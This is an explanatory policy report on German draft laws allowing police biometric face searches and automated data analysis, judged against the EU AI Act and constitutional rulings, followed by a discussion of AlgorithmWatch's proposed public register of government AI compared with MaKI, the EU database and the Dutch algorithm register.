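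The fourth step is more open to dispute, because a police search has a target. But the prohibition concerns how the images are collected. Police looking for an unknown man cannot collect only his pictures, because they do not yet know which ones are his. They would have to collect everyone's, which is hard to describe as targeted. However, a database of photos copied only from the accounts of a suspect's known friends probably falls outside the prohibition. So does a database of voices, because Article 5(1)(e) mentions only facial images, although Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann object to voice matching too. Their argument from the AI Act therefore works against a general search for faces, but they need the constitution and data protection law to oppose other parts of the drafts.

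According to the VPN company Mysterium VPN, the ministry replied that the police would search only existing data and would not create a new database. The draft also excludes matching with live webcams and requires a prosecutor's order in each case. Limiting searches to existing data does not resolve the problem, because the photos may already be online, but somebody still has to extract the face patterns and store them. The reply makes more sense if the police would search a database that already belongs to someone else.

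### Using other people's databases

The drafts allow the police to send the data to public bodies or private companies, in Germany or abroad, including outside the EU, if they cannot do the matching themselves. Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, defended this arrangement before the Bundestag's interior committee in September 2026. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reports her argument that the AI Act forbids the police to collect and store the images themselves, but that they need not do so if they use providers such as PimEyes. Link thus accepted much of AlgorithmWatch's reading of the Act. The remaining dispute is whether the police may use a database that the Act forbids them to build.

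Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann say police may not use companies' face search services, because a state bound by the rule of law cannot use unlawful services. Their main example is Clearview AI, an American company that offers face searches to police. Data protection authorities have fined it 30.5 million euros in the Netherlands, 20 million euros each in France, Greece and Italy, and 7.5 million pounds in Britain. They also doubt that German authorities could make a company in Dubai or the United States delete data the authorities had sent it.

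Article 5(1)(e) leaves some room for the BKA's view. It prohibits using AI systems that create or expand such databases, but does not expressly mention searching a finished one. The police are arguably using a prohibited system if the same system collects the faces and answers the queries, but the case is less clear if a company keeps the two apart. Moving the work abroad is not enough to avoid the Act, which also covers foreign companies when the results of their systems are used in the EU. However, it exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with European police under adequate safeguards, and the drafts allow the police to send data to foreign authorities as well. The argument that the state must not benefit from unlawful services is therefore more useful to Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann here than Article 5 alone.

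A popular argument for the searches is that journalists already do them. Reporters used a face search engine to find photos of Daniela Klette, a former member of the Red Army Faction terrorist group, before the police arrested her in 2024. Verfassungsblog's *„Aber die Journalisten dürfen das doch auch“* (2026) responds that searches by journalists are legally doubtful too. It also criticises section 98d for not specifying which data the police may use, how reliable the software must be or who checks the matches. The last omission is serious because a mistaken match can make an innocent person a suspect.

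Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig says it would be negligent to withhold such tools and that humans would still make the decisions, according to *Digital dragnet search*, heise online's report on the cabinet's approval of the drafts. AlgorithmWatch started a petition against the plans in mid-April. It had more than 167,000 signatures by the first reading on 8 July, according to Baack's *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (2026). The Left rejected biometric mass recognition altogether, whereas the Greens wanted to allow photo searches under certain conditions. AlgorithmWatch saw no room for such a compromise.

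Sombetzki, not Vieth-Ditlmann, represented AlgorithmWatch at the hearing on 21 September. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP praised the bill for distinguishing between public data and protected private communication. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal college for public administration, thought its safeguards insufficient. The government had relied on earlier Constitutional Court rulings about video surveillance and number plate scanning, but he said they could not be applied to face searches. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann instead argue from the number plate rulings that if the court set high standards for number plates, faces need even more protection. The Bundestag had not yet voted on the bills at the time of the hearing.

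### Linking police databases

The same bills would allow the BKA, the Federal Police and criminal investigators to analyse large amounts of police data automatically. The best-known product for this is Gotham, made by the American company Palantir. *Die Vermessung des Verdachts* (Trapp, 2026) describes how such systems are supposed to reveal connections hidden in separate files and databases. Suppose a woman reports a burglary and leaves her phone number. Years later the police find the number on a drug dealer's phone, because he once bought a bicycle from her. The software can link the two files within seconds, but an officer still has to find out that the connection is harmless.

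Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that even before anyone runs a search, the police combine data on suspects, victims, witnesses and uninvolved people in a permanent pool. The laws that authorise this set no time limits or thresholds for storage, and he considers them unconstitutional for that reason alone.

On 16 February 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled on such analysis in a case about the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg (1 BvR 1547/19). It held that automated analysis is a separate interference with fundamental rights, even if the police collected the data lawfully, because it can produce new knowledge about people. How strict the conditions must be depends on which data the software includes and what it may do with them. A law that allows far-reaching analysis must require a sufficiently specific danger to especially important interests, such as life or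 liberty. The rules in Hesse and Hamburg did not meet this standard.

Under the judgment, lawmakers can either allow powerful analysis in a few serious cases or restrict the data and methods and allow analysis more often. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, consider the choice of data the most important way to limit the intrusion and cannot understand why lawmakers make so little use of it. Lawmakers could, for instance, exclude data on witnesses and victims.

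The 2026 drafts do little to settle these concerns. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises the low thresholds and the lack of a judge's order in sections 98d and 98e, the new provisions on biometric searches and data analysis. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Stellungnahme Digitale Ermittlungsbefugnisse* notes that the draft would permit Gotham and contains no rules to protect sensitive police data from errors, leaks or misuse. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds that the drafts do not address discrimination or how people could defend themselves in court. The AI Act could offer some protection, since Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, expects such tools to usually count as high-risk. This would require documentation and human oversight, but would not determine whose data the police may pool.

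Several states already use this kind of software. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, counts two pending constitutional complaints against laws passed since the judgment, so the court may have to explain its limits again. Löffelmann told the September hearing that automated analysis was probably the most powerful tool to come before lawmakers in 25 years.

Vieth-Ditlmann has said little about such software in his own name. His 2017 paper with Ben Wagner dealt with predictive policing, a different use of police data. AlgorithmWatch signed Humanistische Union's *Haltung zeigen, Menschenrechte verteidigen, biometrische Gesichtserkennung stoppen*, a coalition letter that rejects the plans for automated data analysis. In April 2026, Vieth-Ditlmann and Sombetzki addressed only biometric matching because they lacked time. For data analysis, they referred readers to a joint statement that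 the lawyers' association RAV had published under the heading "Lex Palantir".

The *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung* of 1 April 2026 covers both biometric matching and Palantir-type analysis. Humanistische Union's joint statement on the same draft laws, *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit*, rejects the new powers on principle, for both prosecuting and preventing crimes. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann's own paper also objects to letting private companies train IT products on personal data.

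## A public register of AI used by government

People who distrust a tax office's software cannot choose a different tax office, as they could with a bank. In the May 2025 policy paper *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland*, Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta argue that authorities therefore have a special responsibility to let people see and check authorities' use of AI. They call for an AI transparency register, a mandatory public list of the AI systems that German authorities use. The paper came out of a research project by AlgorithmWatch, the German Research Institute for Public Administration and NExT, a network of digital specialists in the civil service.

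Vanessa Weeke had already examined for the Bertelsmann Stiftung whether Germany could set up an AI register, and Vieth-Ditlmann had already asked the Bundestag for one at the May 2024 hearing. He and his co-authors do not oppose the use of AI in public offices. In the legal study behind the policy paper, *Ein KI-Transparenzregister für die öffentliche Verwaltung*, Botta (2025) argues that the administration cannot cope with its growing workload and staff shortage without more automation.

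### What authorities use AI for

The policy paper mentions uses such as tax audits, chatbots for citizens and job placement. A tax office can use AI to select returns for officials to examine. If the system learned from earlier audits, it may keep selecting the kinds of taxpayers whom officials used to audit most. Taxpayers who are asked for receipts can't tell from the request that AI selected their returns.

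A chatbot can state a wrong deadline convincingly, and a person who relies on it may apply for a benefit too late. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Generative KI für die Verwaltung?* (2025) observes that accurate answers have so far not been a defined goal. For most chatbots, the AI Act requires little more than making sure people know they are talking to a machine.

In job placement, software can forecast how likely an unemployed person is to find work. If advisers then give less training to people with a poor forecast, those people's chances get worse. The same kind of forecast can also help people. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a study by the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), reports that the benefits agency UWV uses one to find people who may have no income when their unemployment benefit ends, so that it can offer them more support. A useful register therefore has to describe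 both the software and what the authority does with it.

### The proposal of May 2025

The register would cover every AI system that federal and state authorities use, or have used, in their regular work, whatever its risk class. Pilots and tests would stay out, because they change often and some never go into use. This would keep the list manageable, but people would learn of a system only after the authority had introduced it. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) point out in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that other groups recommend earlier entries so that citizens can have a say in time. A reasonable compromise would be to include pilots that affect real people, since a forecast can harm a jobseeker just as much during a trial.

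Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta adopt the AI Act's definition of AI so that entries match the EU's database, but this excludes some automated decision-making. According to Peljto and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines list linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of techniques that are not AI. Logistic regression is a common way to estimate someone's chance of finding work, so an office might use it to score every jobseeker in a city without having to register the tool. In October 2025 Sombetzki asked for transparency about all automated decision systems in public bodies, which would include such tools.

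Each entry would have 27 fields in three groups:

- **The authority:** its name, address and role under the AI Act, among other details.
- **The system:** its purpose and effects, the information it uses, how it works, and when the authority switched it on or off.
- **The risks:** the risk class, the risks the authority has found, what it does about them, and the results of the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments.

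The authority would not have to describe its training data in detail. The policy paper argues that the data varies and changes so much that the work would outweigh the benefit. But a line on where the data came from and which years it covers would take little effort and help researchers look for bias. A network of European cities has already developed a standard with a separate field for training data.

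The authority responsible for a system would supply the entry. The body that coordinates enforcement of the AI Act, currently the Bundesnetzagentur, would check it, reviewing any free text by hand. It would ask for corrections and could impose sanctions, possibly including fines, on an authority that did not respond. Fines would be possible only if lawmakers lifted the KI-MIG's ban on fining public bodies. Readers could also report mistakes.

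The policy paper accepts that some systems must remain secret, mainly to protect defence and the intelligence services. It rejects a blanket exemption for areas such as policing or border control. An authority would have to justify secrecy to the supervisor for each system, and the supervisor would report regularly on these decisions. Even a short entry about a police system could help criminals in some cases, but not in all. The Dutch police, for example, told the Algemene Rekenkamer that they used 23 AI systems, one of which helps people report online fraud.

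For trade secrets and personal data, the law would require the authority to weigh the interests in each case, so suppliers would have no automatic veto. The risk to suppliers would also be limited, because the entry needs only a general explanation of how the system works and no code.

The policy paper contains no estimate of what the register would cost. Officials can enter a system's name and purpose quickly, but the risk fields take longer if nobody has assessed the risks yet. In the Dutch study, organisations could show no risk assessment for 54 per cent of the systems they reported. Authorities should assess systems that affect people's rights anyway, though a full assessment would be excessive for a simple translation tool. Sombetzki also expects savings, because one register could replace several voluntary platforms and help authorities find software they can reuse. A link to the EU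 database would avoid double entries.

Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta want parliament to establish the register by law. They argue that the government may not introduce a national register through internal rules alone, because the constitution requires parliament to decide essential questions itself, particularly where fundamental rights are involved. There is also a practical argument for a law, since a reluctant authority can ignore a recommendation.

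The Bundestag cannot impose a joint register on all state authorities, however, because it can make rules for them only where they carry out federal law. The policy paper therefore recommends a constitutional amendment, which needs a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. Its second choice is a treaty between the federal government and the states. Five months later, Sombetzki made a more modest demand that was easier to meet. She wanted the KI-MIG to create a register for federal authorities.

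### The EU database

Article 71 of the AI Act provides for an EU database, but it covers only high-risk systems, and its police, migration and border entries are closed to the public. In June 2026, Peljto and colleagues still described it as unavailable.

The Dutch tax administration shows how much such a database can miss. Ministerie van Financiën (2025), the Dutch finance ministry, reported that the tax administration had no algorithms in the high-risk category and 84 in the next one, which covers other algorithms with a significant impact. The Court of Audit also saw an incentive for authorities to avoid the Act's strict requirements by not classifying a system as high-risk. A register that covers every risk class includes a system even if the authority gives it a low classification.

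### The federal marketplace

The federal government has run its own list of AI systems since January 2025, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), or MaKI. It started with 46 systems in use and had 48 when the policy paper appeared. In May 2026 it had 115, plus 205 at other stages, such as planning or decommissioning. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues called the entries voluntary, patchy and often incomprehensible.

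The rules of July 2025, *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (2025), go a little further. They require authorities to enter systems in use that fall under the AI Act's registration duty, and recommend entering the rest. Authorities may leave out common commercial software if it is not high-risk, has no bearing on fundamental rights as they use it, and needed no major adaptation. This exemption is sensible for a spell checker that hundreds of offices use, but the official who would have to write the entry also judges whether fundamental rights are at stake.

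A second official, responsible for the same ministry or municipality, checks whether each entry is plausible and complete. Nobody from outside has to review the entries. Classified information must be left out, and the rules do not provide for a public count of the systems omitted for this reason.

Peljto and colleagues assessed MaKI with a checklist they based on a technical concept that Lorenz had written for the same project. The basic descriptions met the checklist reasonably well. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system they analysed, with no public explanation. Entries gave a risk class but no details. AlgorithmWatch published Lorenz's concept, so the audit measures the government's list against its critics' standard, though the empty fields would be a shortcoming under any standard.

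They conclude that MaKI mainly helps officials learn from each other. This is partly what the government intended. The federal digital ministry's presentation *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (BMDS, 2026) lists networking and a better public image as core aims alongside transparency.

### The Dutch register

The Netherlands has had a national register since 2022. It includes algorithms that are not AI, and grew from 675 entries in January 2025 to 1,000 in September, according to the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025).

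The register was far from complete in 2024, when the Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had tried out. They reported 433, of which only 22, or 5 per cent, were in the register. That figure somewhat understates the register's coverage, because the 433 include experiments and systems no longer in use, and not all of them had to be listed. But 120 were in use, and even if all 22 registered systems were among them, the register covered fewer than one in five. More than half of municipalities had registered nothing, according to a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen that Peljto and colleagues summarise.

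Dutch ministries have since promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the interior ministry still saw no immediate need for a legal duty to register them. It preferred common standards that auditors can check, and asked the government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries.

The Dutch figures support the German demand for a mandatory register, because after about two years of voluntary entries, most of the AI in use was still missing. Even a legal requirement would not lead authorities to register software they do not know they have. A few organisations told the Court of Audit they were not sure whether they were using AI that the Act prohibits.

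### What a jobseeker could find out

Suppose an employment office buys software that estimates each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. Advisers see the estimate when they decide who gets a training place. A woman who did not get a place wants to know whether software influenced the decision.

| Source | Would the tool be listed? | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | Only if it is high-risk and the high-risk rules already apply | Who uses it, its purpose, and summaries of impact assessments |
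| MaKI | If the office has entered it | Its purpose, its risk class and a contact, but probably no assessment results |
| Register proposed in 2025 | Yes, if it meets the AI Act's definition and is not a pilot | Its purpose and effects, the kind of data it uses, known risks, countermeasures and assessment results |
| Dutch register, if she lived there | If the agency has entered it | Its purpose, its data and how it works, but rarely a fundamental rights assessment |

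The first row is not certain. The Act lists AI that helps authorities decide who receives essential public benefits and services, but the office could argue that a training place is not essential. In the Netherlands, what she found would depend on how thoroughly UWV had registered its algorithms. It had nine in the register in mid-2025, according to Ministerie van SZW, the social affairs ministry.

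She could not learn from any of the four sources what estimate she got or whether her adviser relied on it. She would have to ask the office, for instance by requesting her personal data. The proposed register would help her ask the right question. If she was returning from parental leave and the entry listed poor accuracy for that group as a known risk, she could use that to make a complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur precise enough. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues do not want the register to be a tool for checking whether a system is lawful.

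### Effects on authorities

There is less evidence that publication changes what authorities decide. Nieuwenhuizen found that Dutch supervisors and watchdog groups considered the published information of limited use, and that only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. She also found that registration made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what legal basis it had and how to manage its risks. From this and other research, Peljto and colleagues conclude that registers work better for internal management than for public scrutiny. If so, much of the benefit comes before an authority puts a system into use, which is another reason to ask for entries earlier than the policy paper does.

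A selective register can also mislead readers into thinking that government uses AI only in harmless ways. The early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki listed mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, according to research by Cath and Jansen that Peljto and colleagues cite. Mandatory entries and regular reports on secret systems would reduce this risk. Someone would still have to read the entries, probably mostly journalists, researchers and organisations like AlgorithmWatch.

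### The position in late 2026

The federal government has not adopted the proposal, and the KI-MIG creates no register. In June, Peljto and colleagues knew of no concrete plan for a new federal register. The Bundestag's lobby register still listed the aim in the summer, in AlgorithmWatch's *Einführung eines umfassenden KI-Transparenzregisters* (2024) and in *Einführung eines KI-Transparenzregisters* (2024) by Bündnis F5, an alliance that includes AlgorithmWatch.

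The government is instead building on MaKI, which its rules describe as the basis for a central transparency register. IT-Planungsrat (2025), a paper for the council in which the federal and state governments coordinate their IT, set out a pilot with states and municipalities and MaKI's transfer into the council's own structures from December 2025. This could widen MaKI's reach without the constitutional amendment that Vieth-Ditlmann and his co-authors want, but it would not create a general legal duty to use MaKI.

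At state level, a bill that reached the parliament of Hesse in May 2025 provides for a transparency register that is easy for citizens to use (Hessischer Landtag, 2025). The register follows the model of the one for high-risk applications, so it could leave out the same everyday systems as the EU database.
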